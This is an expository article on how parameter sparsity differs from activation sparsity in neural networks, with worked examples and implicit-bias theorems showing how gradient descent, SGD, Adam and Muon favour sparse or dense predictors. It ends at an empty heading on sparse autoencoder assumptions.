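# Sparsity of learned parameters and sparsity of feature activations

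## Two kinds of sparsity in a neural network

In deep learning, sparsity means that most of the numbers in some list are zero. Parameter sparsity means that most of a network's weights, the numbers it learns in training, are zero. The weights stay fixed after training, so the same ones are zero for every input. Activation sparsity means that, for any one input, most of the numbers the network computes on the way to an output are zero. Which ones are nonzero changes from input to input.

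Each kind of sparsity has its own literature. A family of theorems gives conditions under which gradient descent, the standard training method, ends at a solution with few nonzero weights, even though the training objective doesn't penalize the number of nonzero weights. Sparse autoencoders, a tool for interpreting the internal states of language models, are based on the premise that each input activates only a few of a network's many features. The theorems are about weights, so they don't directly support this premise about activations, although the shared name can suggest that they do.

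*Sparsity in Deep Learning* (Hoefler, Alistarh and colleagues, 2021), a survey of more than 300 papers, calls the two properties "model" sparsity and "ephemeral" sparsity. Model sparsity keeps the same pattern of zeros for all inputs, while ephemeral sparsity arises separately for each example.

### Weights, activations and features

A neural network is a function $f(x; w)$ that turns an input $x$ into an output through a series of layers, each made up of units called neurons. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a nonlinear function to produce its activation. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, $\max(0, z)$, which replaces negative sums with exactly zero.

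Training usually starts from random weights. A loss function $L(w)$ measures the network's average error on a set of examples. Gradient descent computes the gradient $\nabla L(w)$, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and takes a small step in the opposite direction: $w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla L(w)$, where $\eta$ sets the step size. After many such steps, training stops and the weights stay fixed, but the network still computes new activations for each input.

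The simplest model is linear, $f(x) = \sum_j \beta_j x_j$, with one number $\beta_j$ for each coordinate of the input. *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2020) uses "predictor" for the function that a model computes, and distinguishes the vector $\beta$ from the numbers that training adjusts. The distinction matters because a model can compute each $\beta_j$ from several trainable numbers, as a diagonal linear network does by multiplying two of them. When a theorem guarantees a sparse solution for a linear model, "sparse" means that $\beta$ has few nonzero entries.

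A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a sentence being in French. Researchers disagree about where in the network to look for features. The oldest answer is that each neuron is a feature. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) recounts that much of the field gave this up, partly because single neurons fired on many unrelated inputs. The alternative is to treat a feature as a direction in the space of activations. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill and Klindt, 2024) describes an activation vector as a weighted sum of such directions, $y = \sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i d_i$, where the directions $d_i$ form a dictionary shared by all inputs and the coefficients $a_i$ form the code of one input. There can be more features than $y$ has dimensions, which is called superposition.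 The directions then cannot all be at right angles to one another, so features that are active together interfere.

Recent work gives new reasons to treat individual neurons as features. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons are as sparse a set of features as the directions that sparse autoencoders learn. The definitions that follow apply to both neurons and learned directions, but a count made with one may not hold for the other.

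### The table of activations

Ngiam, Koh and colleagues, in *Sparse Filtering*, reason about activations with a matrix that holds the activity of every feature on every example. Here is a small one, turned so that each row is an input and each column a feature:

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Feature 5 | Active features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 1.2 | 0 | 2 |
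| Input 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Input 3 | 0 | 2.1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 2 |
| Input 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.7 | 0.3 | 2 |
| Share of inputs on which it fires | 25% | 25% | 0% | 100% | 25% | |

The weight vector is a separate object with one entry per column. If it is $w = (0, 2, 5, 0, -1)$, the prediction for input 3 is $2 \times 2.1 = 4.2$.

Parameter sparsity is the number of zeros in $w$, two out of five in this example. It involves no average over inputs, because a trained network uses the same weights for every input. In a network with many layers, we count the zeros in all the weight matrices.

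Activation sparsity is measured by counting the nonzero entries in a row, which are the features active on one input. This count is the row's L0 norm, and papers usually report its mean over many inputs, which here is 1.75 features out of 5. Ngiam and colleagues use the neuroscientists' term "population sparsity" for having few active features per input. Counting down a column gives the share of inputs on which one feature fires, and they say a feature that fires on few inputs has "lifetime sparsity". This share is naturally averaged over features.

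A column of zeros, like that of feature 3, belongs to a neuron that is never active on these inputs, so its weight has no effect on the predictions. Gradient descent leaves this weight at its initial value, which is how feature 3 can have the largest weight of the five. The weight doesn't change because, for squared error, the gradient with respect to $w_j$ is proportional to the sum, over all inputs, of the error times the entry in column $j$, and this sum is zero when the column is all zeros. Feature 4 is the reverse case: it is active on every input, but the predictor does not use it.

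The mean share of active features per input always equals the mean firing frequency, because both are the number of nonzero cells in the table divided by its size (7/20, or 35%, here). A low mean is therefore ambiguous. If three neurons in a layer of 100 fire on every input and the other 97 never fire, the mean is 3%, but the layer is effectively a dense layer of three neurons. The mean is also 3% if every neuron fires on a different 3% of inputs, and in that case the set of active neurons changes with the input.

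Li, You and colleagues (2022), in *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon*, faced this ambiguity when they found that only about 3% of activations were nonzero in T5, a language model whose neurons use ReLU. They counted how often each neuron in the first encoder layer fired across 409,600 token positions. About 93.5% of the neurons fired less than 10% of the time, and a few fired around half the time. Even the least active neuron fired on about 0.001% of positions, or roughly four. The other layers were similar. *Supervised Training of Siamese Spiking Neural Networks with Earth Mover's Distance* (2022) reports a similar pattern in a spiking network, whose units send discrete pulses. About 15% of its hidden neurons respond to any one image, different images activate different neurons, and a negligible number never fire.

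*A Theoretical Explanation of Activation Sparsity through Flat Minima and Adversarial Robustness* (2023) concludes that neither dead neurons nor extreme weight sparsity can explain activation sparsity, because every neuron is active on some sample. This rules out dead neurons, but the only form of weight sparsity it rules out is the case in which a neuron has lost all its incoming weights. A neuron with two or three remaining inputs could still fire rarely.

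Inferring sparse columns from sparse rows requires an extra assumption. Ngiam and colleagues use high dispersal, which means that all features have about the same mean squared activation. The zeros then spread roughly evenly over the columns, so if few features are active per input, each feature fires on few inputs. This evenness is not guaranteed. In *How Can We Be So Dense?*, Ahmad and Scheinkman (2019) kept only the $k$ strongest activations in each layer and set the rest to zero, which fixes the number of active units in each row. They noted that a small number of units could still dominate, so they tracked how often each unit was among the $k$ strongest and favored those that had been inactive recently.

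Counting zeros also ignores how large the other entries are. For a graded measure, *Accuracy optimized neural networks do not effectively model optic flow tuning* uses a formula from neuroscience,

$$s = \frac{1 - \frac{1}{N}\,\frac{(\sum_i r_i)^2}{\sum_i r_i^2}}{1 - \frac{1}{N}},$$

which is 0 when all $N$ responses are equal and 1 when only one of them is nonzero. The $r_i$ can be the responses of all units to one stimulus or the responses of one unit to all stimuli, and the choice makes a great difference. If the three busy neurons in the 100-neuron layer above always have the same activation, every row scores 0.98. The three busy columns score 0, and for the 97 silent ones $s$ is undefined.

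Most current language models have hardly any activations that are exactly zero. Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, point out that these models' activation functions are smoother than ReLU and leave many activations only near zero. The researchers instead zero the smallest entries of each activation vector and find the highest share of zeros at which the model retains at least 99% of its accuracy. This measures how much activity a model can do without, so the result depends on the task and on how much loss one accepts.

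The percentage also depends on which neurons are counted. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied a model that sends each token to a few blocks of neurons, called experts. Zeroing the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts raised the loss by only 2.9%. Another block handles every token, and inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, calculated that the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons when this block is included, compared with 7.8% when it is left out. The same post applied the 2.9% limit on added loss to 23 open models. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number needed (the L0) rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The largest model is therefore sparser than the smallest by percentage but less sparse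 by L0.

### Two models with 100 features

Neither kind of sparsity implies the other, and two linear models are enough to show it.

The first example is the test problem of Woodworth and colleagues, with specific sizes filled in. Each input is a list of 100 independent draws from a standard normal distribution. Apart from a little noise, the correct output depends on only three of them, because the true weight vector has three entries equal to $1/\sqrt{3} \approx 0.58$ and 97 zeros. If training finds this vector, parameter sparsity is 97%. But a normal draw is zero with probability zero, so all 100 input features are active on every input. Rotating the axes would not make the activations sparse, since a list of independent standard normal draws has the same distribution after any rotation. Most rotations would, however, make all 100 entries of the weight vector nonzero.

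Suppose instead that a vocabulary has 100 words and each input is a single word, represented by a vector with a 1 in that word's place and zeros elsewhere (a one-hot vector). The model has to give each word a score, and no word's correct score is zero. Each row of the table has one nonzero entry, the fewest possible for an input that is not blank. O'Neill and Klindt mention one-hot codes as a form of sparse coding equivalent to clustering. If the words are equally common, each feature fires on 1% of inputs. The weights, however, are all nonzero. The prediction for word $j$ is $w_j$, so the only weight vector that fits the data is the full list of correct scores, and no training method can find a sparse one that fits.

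The two are easy to mix up partly because both leave few nonzero products $w_j x_j$ in a prediction. With Gaussian inputs, 3 of the 100 products are nonzero, always the same three. With one-hot inputs, only one product is nonzero, and which one depends on the word. Ahmad and Scheinkman combine both kinds of sparsity in networks where the share of nonzero products in a layer is approximately the share of active inputs times the share of nonzero weights. They had to impose each kind separately, holding a random selection of weights at zero throughout training and keeping only the strongest activations.

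### Circuit sparsity

A third kind of sparsity concerns the connections between features. Leo Gao distinguishes it from the other two in a short post, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*. In Gao's terms, activation sparsity means that every feature activates only occasionally, which is a property of the table's columns. Circuit sparsity means that most features are not connected to most other features. Weight sparsity, called parameter sparsity here, means that most weights are zero.

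Gao adds that weight sparsity implies circuit sparsity if the features are the model's neurons and residual channels (the coordinates of the running vector that layers read from and add to). The implication depends on this choice of features. Suppose a matrix $W$ carries activations from one layer to the next. Ignoring nonlinearities, the connection from a feature with direction $d$ to a feature with direction $e$ has strength $e^\top W d = \sum_{i,j} e_i W_{ij} d_j$. If both directions are single neurons, the sum reduces to one entry of $W$, so a zero in the matrix is a missing connection. If the directions spread over many neurons, the sum includes many entries, so a matrix with few nonzero entries can connect most pairs of features, and a matrix full of nonzero entries can connect very few.

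Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained language models with most weights held at zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections. In Gao's view, this makes it certain that the interactions are sparse, but such models are very expensive to train. Other methods, including a variant of the sparse autoencoder, aim for sparse circuits without sparse weights.

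Circuit sparsity does not determine how many features are active on an input. In the Gaussian model, the output connects to only 3 of the 100 features, though all 100 are active. In the one-hot model, the output connects to every feature, but only one is active on a given input.

### From a theorem about weights to a claim about activations

The two linear models show that we cannot infer the sparsity of the activations from the number of nonzero weights alone. They leave open how the two kinds of sparsity are related in a deep network, because in both models the activations come straight from the data and training changes only $w$. In a hidden layer, training also changes the table of activations. If the rows of a matrix $X$ are the inputs to a ReLU layer and the columns of $K$ are the weights of its neurons, the table is $A = \max(0, XK)$, and gradient descent adjusts $K$. The effect can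 be large. Li and colleagues found that about half the entries in T5's tables were nonzero before training and 2.7% afterwards, even though the loss had no term that penalized activity.

The absence of such a term matters. *Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference* (2025), a survey, distinguishes inherent activation sparsity, where the zeros come from the activation function itself, from sparsity that engineers induce with extra loss terms or similar devices. A sparse autoencoder's code is usually sparse for the second reason, since its training loss typically includes a penalty on the size of the coefficients. But the method's premise is about the network under study, which had no such penalty. A theorem about implicit bias, the unforced tendencies of gradient descent, is at least the right sort of result to bear on that premise. It remains to be seen whether any theorem that guarantees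 few nonzero entries in $\beta$ also limits the number of nonzero entries in a row of $A$.

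## How gradient descent finds predictors with few nonzero weights

The best-known theorem about parameter sparsity concerns linear regression with more weights than training examples. Many weight vectors then fit the examples exactly, so the training procedure determines which one is learned. If training adjusts the weights directly, gradient descent from zero finds the solution with the smallest $\ell_2$ norm (Euclidean length), which usually has no zero weights. If each weight is instead a product of two trainable numbers that start close to zero, gradient descent ends near the solution with the smallest $\ell_1$ norm, which often has few nonzero weights.

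### One equation in two unknowns

A single training example can show the difference. Suppose the input is $(1, 2)$ and the correct output is 2. A linear model fits this example whenever $\beta_1 + 2\beta_2 = 2$, so the solutions form a line. The point on that line with the smallest $\ell_2$ norm is $(0.4, 0.8)$, and the point with the smallest $\ell_1$ norm is $(0, 1)$. A unit of $\beta_2$ adds twice as much to the output as a unit of $\beta_1$, so using $\beta_2$ alone minimizes the sum of absolute values.

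Gradient descent on $\beta$ itself, starting from zero, ends at $(0.4, 0.8)$. The gradient of the squared error is always a multiple of the input $(1, 2)$, so the weights move in that direction until they meet the line. *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks* (Bartolomaeus and Rauhut, 2026) shows that, in general, every step is a combination of the training inputs, so the only exact fit the weights can reach is the one closest to the starting point in $\ell_2$ distance.

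Now suppose we write each weight as a difference of two squares, $\beta_i = u_i^2 - v_i^2$, start every $u_i$ and $v_i$ at the same positive number $\alpha$, and train $u$ and $v$ instead of $\beta$. The model can still represent every linear function, and it still starts at $\beta = 0$. Woodworth and colleagues chose this form of the two-layer diagonal linear network for convenience. If the two factors of a product start with equal magnitudes, their magnitudes stay equal during training, so a square can replace the product. Subtracting a second square allows negative weights.

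### From gradient flow to the l1 norm

The derivation uses gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent as the steps become infinitely small. Let the rows of $X$ be the training inputs, $y$ the correct outputs and $r = y - X\beta$ the current errors. For the loss $\frac{1}{2}\|X\beta - y\|_2^2$, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{du_i}{dt} = 2u_i\,(X^\top r)_i, \qquad \frac{dv_i}{dt} = -2v_i\,(X^\top r)_i.$$

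Each number changes at a rate proportional to its own value, so it grows or shrinks exponentially. Let $\nu = 4\int_0^\infty r\,dt$ be the errors added up over the whole of training. At the end,

$$u_i = \alpha\, e^{(X^\top \nu)_i/2}, \qquad v_i = \alpha\, e^{-(X^\top \nu)_i/2}, \qquad \beta_i = u_i^2 - v_i^2 = 2\alpha^2 \sinh\big((X^\top \nu)_i\big).$$

The next step is to find a function that has its minimum at this point. By the method of Lagrange multipliers, an exact solution $\beta$ minimizes a convex function $Q$ among all exact solutions if $\nabla Q(\beta) = X^\top \nu$ for some vector $\nu$. Inverting the formula for $\beta_i$ gives $\operatorname{arcsinh}(\beta_i / 2\alpha^2) = (X^\top \nu)_i$. The condition therefore holds if the left-hand side is the derivative of $Q$ with respect to $\beta_i$, and integrating it gives

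$$Q_\alpha(\beta) = \sum_i \left[\beta_i \operatorname{arcsinh}\!\left(\frac{\beta_i}{2\alpha^2}\right) - \sqrt{\beta_i^2 + 4\alpha^4} + 2\alpha^2\right].$$

This potential is strictly convex, so it has only one minimum among the zero-error solutions. Woodworth and colleagues prove that if the flow reaches zero error, it ends at that minimum.

The starting value $\alpha$ controls the shape of the potential. When $\alpha$ is large, $\beta_i/2\alpha^2$ is small and arcsinh is nearly linear, so $Q_\alpha$ is close to $\sum_i \beta_i^2/4\alpha^2$, and minimizing it is the same as minimizing the $\ell_2$ norm. When $\alpha$ is small, $\beta_i/2\alpha^2$ is large in absolute value for nonzero weights. Arcsinh grows only logarithmically in that range, and the slope of each term is about $\ln(|\beta_i|/\alpha^2)$ in absolute value. As $\alpha$ goes to 0, the slope is dominated by $\ln(1/\alpha^2)$,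 which is the same for every weight. The potential then approaches $\ln(1/\alpha^2)\sum_i |\beta_i|$, a multiple of the $\ell_1$ norm.

The speed of the weights gives a more intuitive explanation. The product $u_i v_i$ equals $\alpha^2$ throughout training, and it follows that

$$\frac{d\beta_i}{dt} = 4\sqrt{\beta_i^2 + 4\alpha^4}\;(X^\top r)_i.$$

For the same value of $(X^\top r)_i$, a larger weight changes faster than a smaller one. With a small $\alpha$, the weights that most reduce the error grow first and fit the data before the others have grown much.

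In the example, $\nu$ is a single number, with $\beta_1 = 2\alpha^2\sinh\nu$ and $\beta_2 = 2\alpha^2\sinh 2\nu$. Solving $\beta_1 + 2\beta_2 = 2$ for $\nu$ gives the end point of the flow:

| Starting value $\alpha$ | $\beta_1$ | $\beta_2$ | $\ell_1$ norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.400 | 0.800 | 1.200 |
| 1 | 0.394 | 0.803 | 1.197 |
| 0.1 | 0.097 | 0.952 | 1.048 |
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.995 | 1.005 |

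At $\alpha = 0.01$, both $u_1^2$ and $u_2^2$ start at 0.0001. By the end of training $u_1^2$ has grown about 100-fold and $u_2^2$ about 10,000-fold, because the exponent is twice as large for the second weight.

The first weight never becomes exactly zero. Every $u_i$ and $v_i$ is $\alpha$ times an exponential, so none of them can reach zero in training, and their squares cancel only if $(X^\top\nu)_i$ is exactly zero. For any positive $\alpha$, the predictor is therefore sparse only if we count weights below some threshold as zeros, and it becomes exactly sparse only in the limit $\alpha \to 0$.

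### How small the starting value must be

The potential approaches the $\ell_1$ norm slowly as $\alpha$ shrinks. After division by $\ln(1/\alpha^2)$, it differs from the $\ell_1$ norm by a term of order $1/\ln(1/\alpha^2)$, so halving the difference requires squaring $\alpha$. The weights in the table approach the least-$\ell_1$ solution faster than this because one input is twice the other. With the equation $\beta_1 + 1.1\beta_2 = 1.1$, the least-$\ell_1$ solution is still $(0, 1)$, but the two weights grow at almost the same rate. Reducing $\beta_1$ to 0.01 then requires an $\alpha$ of about $10^{-11}$, whereas $\alpha = 0.01$ was enough in the table's example.

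Woodworth and colleagues show that, for any inputs, the $\ell_1$ norm comes within a factor $1+\epsilon$ of its smallest possible value $\|\beta^*\|_1$ if the starting value $\alpha$ is below both $\exp(-d/(\epsilon\|\beta^*\|_1))$, where $d$ is the number of weights, and a second bound that is usually milder. In the previous section's problem with 100 Gaussian features, where three weights equal $1/\sqrt{3}$, guaranteeing a norm within 10% of the minimum this way requires an $\alpha$ of about $10^{-251}$, assuming the true weights are the least-$\ell_1$ solution. The $\ell_2$ limit is much easier to reach, since an $\alpha$ that grows polynomially is enough.

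That bound covers the worst case, and the requirement is much weaker for well-behaved inputs. *Implicit Regularization for Optimal Sparse Recovery* (Vaškevičius, Kanade and Rebeschini, 2019) assumes the restricted isometry property, which means that $X/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of examples, roughly preserves the length of every sufficiently sparse vector. For the same 100-feature problem and a precision of 0.01, the paper's theorem requires an $\alpha$ of about $2.5 \times 10^{-9}$. The weights that should be zero then stay below a constant times $\sqrt{\alpha}$.

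Their theorem also covers noisy outputs and gradient descent with a finite step size, provided that training stops early. Training until the error is zero would fit the noise as well. The stopping time acts much like the penalty strength in the lasso, the standard regression method that adds an explicit $\ell_1$ penalty to the loss. Training for longer corresponds to a weaker penalty. In their simulations, gradient descent fitted the nonzero weights one at a time, whereas the lasso tended to fit them all together.

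A tiny $\alpha$ also slows training. The point where all the $u_i$ and $v_i$ are zero is a saddle point, where the gradient vanishes, so the closer training starts to this point, the longer it takes to get away. Woodworth and colleagues suggest using the largest $\alpha$ that still generalizes well. In their experiments, this value rose quickly once there were slightly more training examples than the minimum.

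### When the least-l1 solution is the sparsest

A small $\ell_1$ norm does not always mean few nonzero weights. For $\beta_1 + \beta_2 = 1$, every point between $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ has an $\ell_1$ norm of 1. By symmetry, the flow ends at $(0.5, 0.5)$ for any value of $\alpha$, where both weights are nonzero.

Even a unique least-$\ell_1$ solution may not be the sparsest. For the equations $\beta_1 + 0.4\beta_3 = 1$ and $\beta_2 + 0.4\beta_3 = 1$, the sparsest solution is $(0, 0, 2.5)$, with an $\ell_1$ norm of 2.5, but the least-$\ell_1$ solution is $(1, 1, 0)$, with a norm of 2. The third feature has small values, so using it requires a large weight. Rescaling the features can therefore change which predictor the flow finds. Still, a unique least-$\ell_1$ solution never has more nonzero weights than there are training examples.

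The original equation $\beta_1 + 2\beta_2 = 2$ has two sparsest solutions, $(0, 1)$ and $(2, 0)$. If the data came from $(2, 0)$, a flow with small $\alpha$ would end near $(0, 1)$, which is just as sparse but wrong. Vaškevičius and colleagues cite the restricted nullspace property, the exact condition that excludes such cases when there is no noise. Minimizing the $\ell_1$ norm recovers every vector with at most $k$ nonzero entries if and only if each nonzero vector $h$ with $Xh = 0$ has less than half of its $\ell_1$ norm in any $k$ of its entries. Here $h = (2, -1)$ has two thirds of its norm in the first entry, so the condition fails for $k = 1$.

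Random inputs satisfy the condition with high probability once there are enough of them. With Gaussian inputs, this takes on the order of $k \log(d/k)$ examples, far fewer than $d$ if $k$ is small. Woodworth and colleagues point out that the least-$\ell_2$ solution would need a number of examples proportional to $d$ to predict well. So for sparse problems, the starting value can determine whether a model that fits its training data perfectly also works on new data.

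### Depth and uneven starting values

Adding layers to a diagonal network makes the $\ell_1$ limit easier to reach. At depth $D$ the weights are $\beta_i = u_i^D - v_i^D$. If all entries start at $\alpha$, Woodworth and colleagues show, the flow still tends to the least-$\ell_1$ solution as $\alpha$ goes to 0 and to the least-$\ell_2$ solution as $\alpha$ grows. From depth 3 on, however, $\alpha$ only has to be polynomially small. Their potential for general $D$ gives the following values of $\beta_1$ in the two-unknown example, with networks compared at the same initial size $\alpha^D$:

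| Initial size $\alpha^D$ | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.097 | 0.041 |
| 0.0001 | 0.010 | 0.0007 |

The extra depth helps much more with the harder equation $\beta_1 + 1.1\beta_2 = 1.1$. A depth-3 network brings $\beta_1$ down to 0.01 with $\alpha$ at about 0.024, whereas a depth-2 network needed an $\alpha$ of $10^{-11}$.

So far every entry has started at the same value. At depth 2, differences between the starting values stop mattering if the values all shrink in proportion, but they still matter if some shrink faster than others. In that case, *(S)GD over Diagonal Linear Networks* (Even, Pesme and colleagues, 2023) notes that the potential approaches a weighted norm, $\sum_i \ln(1/\alpha_i)|\beta_i|$, which penalizes the entries with the smallest starting values most heavily. In the example, if the parameters that determine $\beta_1$ start at 0.1 and those that determine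 $\beta_2$ start at 0.001, the flow instead ends near $(1.93, 0.04)$, close to the other sparse solution.

The relative size of the layers at initialization also affects which solution gradient descent finds. In *On the Implicit Bias of Initialization Shape*, Azulay, Moroshko and colleagues (2021) analyze networks with $\beta$ built from products $u_i v_i$ whose factors start at different sizes. They measure the imbalance by a number $s$ that is 0 when the factors start at equal size and approaches 1 or $-1$ as one becomes much larger than the other. The potential is determined by $\alpha/(1 - s^2)$, where $\alpha$ is here the product of the two starting magnitudes. A network with a tiny $\alpha$ can therefore still end near the least-$\ell_2$ solution if one layer starts much larger than the other.

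Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Flow Dynamics and Implicit Bias of Diagonal Linear Networks*, follow the whole path of training in the limit where all the starting values shrink to zero together. For a long time all the weights stay near zero. Then one of them grows to a substantial size, and the error falls quickly to the lowest level that this weight allows. After another long wait, the next one grows. The waiting time for a weight is a distance divided by a speed, where the speed is the correlation of its feature with the remaining error and the distance depends on the starting values of the weight's factors.

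The process ends at the solution that minimizes a modified $\ell_1$ norm, in which each weight has its own penalty coefficient, which can differ for positive and negative values. In standard two-layer networks these coefficients are all equal. At depth 3 or more they depend on the relative sizes of the starting values, no matter how small those values are. The plain $\ell_1$ result for deep networks therefore relies on the equal starting values that Woodworth and colleagues assumed. With generic starting values the solution still tends to be sparse, but different weights may be nonzero.

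### Step size and stochastic gradients

Real training takes finite steps and usually computes each gradient from a small random batch of examples (stochastic gradient descent, or SGD). In the diagonal network, both changes act like a smaller $\alpha$. Under gradient flow, the product $u_i v_i$ keeps its initial value $\alpha^2$. A finite step instead multiplies $u_i$ by $1 - a$ and $v_i$ by $1 + a$, where $a$ is proportional to the step size times the gradient, so the product shrinks by a factor of $1 - a^2$. Random batches make each gradient larger, so the product shrinks further.

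Pesme, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion (2021), in *Implicit Bias of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks*, prove a version of this for a continuous-time model of SGD. With high probability the process ends at the minimum of the same potential, but with $\alpha_i$ replaced by

$$\alpha_i \exp\!\left(-2\gamma \left(\frac{X^\top X}{n}\right)_{ii} \int_0^\infty L(\beta_s)\, ds\right),$$

where $\gamma$ is the step size, $n$ the number of examples and $L$ the training loss. The integral is larger when the loss falls slowly, so slower training leads to a sparser predictor. In a test with 40 examples and 100 weights, five of them nonzero, SGD found solutions that generalized better than those of gradient descent from the same start.

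Even and colleagues analyzed training without the continuous-time approximation and found that large steps do not always help. In a problem with 20 examples and 30 weights, of which three were nonzero, larger steps improved the predictor found by SGD but worsened the one found by full-batch gradient descent. The methods differ because a weight's effective starting value shrinks more when its gradients are larger. With single-example batches, the gradients are about equally large for all weights, so all the effective starting values shrink together and the potential moves toward the plain $\ell_1$ norm. Full-batch gradients are largest for the weights that should be nonzero, so their starting values shrink the most and the weighted norm penalizes these weights most.

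Bartolomaeus and Rauhut extend the analysis of discrete steps to any number of layers, for both gradient descent and SGD. They prove that the weights converge to the limit that gradient flow would reach from a slightly different starting point. For gradient descent, the difference between the starting points is at most proportional to the largest step. Earlier work on deep networks had to assume exponentially small steps to carry the result over from gradient flow, so the new theorem is much closer to how people run the algorithm, though it still applies only to diagonal networks.

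### Fully connected networks

Unlike a diagonal network, where each input has its own chain of trainable numbers, a fully connected layer feeds every input to every neuron. A fully connected two-layer linear network computes $\sum_j a_j w_j^\top x$, so its predictor is $\beta = \sum_j a_j w_j$. Azulay and colleagues prove that if gradient flow starts from vanishingly small nonzero values and fits the data, it ends at the solution with the smallest $\ell_2$ norm. In the two-unknown example, that solution is $(0.4, 0.8)$, the same as without a hidden layer.

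The reason is that the weights on different inputs no longer grow separately. The factor $a_j$ multiplies all the entries of $w_j$, so its growth speeds up the growth of every input's weight in the same proportion. A fully connected network also has no preferred axes, since rotating the inputs and the vectors $w_j$ together changes neither the predictions nor the training. A diagonal network singles out the axes of its input, and its predictor becomes sparse along those axes.

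Other architectures favor sparsity in other coordinates. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (Vardi, 2022) summarizes results on linear convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter at every position of the input. Training biases them toward predictors made up of few frequencies, though such a predictor can have a nonzero weight on every input. *A Unifying View on Implicit Bias in Training Linear Neural Networks* (Yun, Krishnan and Mobahi, 2020) covers several of these cases together. For regression, gradient flow minimizes a quantity between a weighted $\ell_1$ norm and the $\ell_2$ norm, in coordinates defined by the architecture.

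In classification, the type of network also affects whether gradient descent favors sparse solutions. On data that a model can classify perfectly, the weights keep growing as the loss approaches zero, and the theorems describe only their direction. For labels $y_i = \pm 1$, this is the direction of the max-margin solution, the $\beta$ with the smallest norm that satisfies $y_i\,\beta^\top x_i \ge 1$ for every example, where the choice of norm depends on the network. Vardi reports that fully connected linear networks of any depth minimize the $\ell_2$ norm, while diagonal networks with $k$ layers are biased toward a small $\ell_{2/k}$ norm, which favors sparsity more strongly as $k$ increases. The hidden weight matrices of the fully connected networks approach rank 1, which makes them simpler but doesn't require any of their entries to be zero.

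For networks with nonlinear layers, there may be no explicit function of the parameters that captures the bias of gradient descent. Azulay and colleagues cite a proof by Vardi and Shamir that no such function exists for a single ReLU neuron trained on squared error.

### Adam, AdamW and Muon

The optimizer is another obstacle to applying the $\ell_1$ theorem to language models. Developers mostly train them with Adam or its variant AdamW, and more recently with Muon. Adam keeps a running average of each parameter's gradient and divides it by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. This removes most of the difference in gradient scale between parameters, so they all move at a similar speed.

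An extreme version of this rule uses only the sign of each gradient. In the two-unknown example, training $\beta$ directly from zero with sign steps increases both weights equally until they reach the line at $(2/3, 2/3)$. This is the solution with the smallest $\ell_\infty$ norm (the largest absolute value among the weights). Keeping this norm small tends to produce many nonzero weights, the opposite of an $\ell_1$ bias.

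The theorems for Adam itself concern classification. *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (2024) proves that Adam is biased toward the $\ell_\infty$ max-margin solution for linear models. Its experiments used a dataset of 50 examples with 50 inputs each, chosen from ten datasets because its $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ solutions differed most. Gradient descent approached the largest possible $\ell_2$ margin, but Adam did not.

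Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*, extend the result to a class of nonlinear networks. They find that Adam is biased toward a small $\ell_\infty$ norm and Muon toward a small spectral norm, which is the largest factor by which a weight matrix can stretch a vector. The proofs assume full-batch gradients, infinitely small steps, a decaying learning rate and weights whose direction converges. They also require a smooth network, which excludes the ordinary ReLU, and they guarantee only a stationary point of the margin problem. The norms here apply to all the trainable parameters. In a diagonal network, capping every $u_i$ and $v_i$ at $c$ caps every product $u_i v_i$ at $c^2$, so a small $\ell_\infty$ norm of the parameters also gives a small $\ell_\infty$ norm of the predictor.

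AdamW adds weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. *Implicit Bias of AdamW* (2024) describes the result as minimizing the loss under a limit on the $\ell_\infty$ norm of the parameters. The limit arises because Adam's normalized step has a roughly bounded size, while the decay grows with the weight, so the decay exceeds the step once a weight is large enough. This limit restricts large weights but doesn't push small ones to zero.

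The $\ell_1$ theorem does not describe how developers train language models, which differ from its setting in both architecture and optimizer. The $\ell_\infty$ results do not fully describe this training either. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) constructs datasets on which Adam with one example per step provably converges to the $\ell_2$ max-margin solution instead. This dependence on batch size matters for language models because each training batch contains a tiny part of the data.

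Adam can even produce sparser predictors than SGD when the training labels contain random noise, a setting studied in *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness* (Li, Wen and Lyu, 2025). Once the loss is small, the noise makes the parameters drift among the solutions. SGD then reduces the sum of the loss's curvatures along the parameter axes, while Adam reduces the sum of their square roots. In a diagonal network with inputs of similar scale, the curvature along $u_i$ is proportional to $u_i^2$. SGD therefore favors a small $\sum_i |\beta_i|$ and Adam a small $\sum_i \sqrt{|\beta_i|}$, which is a stronger preference for sparsity. In the paper's experiments, Adam recovered the sparse weights from less data than SGD. It had no such advantage in deep matrix factorization, where the target solution has low rank.

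## What sparse autoencoders assume about activations

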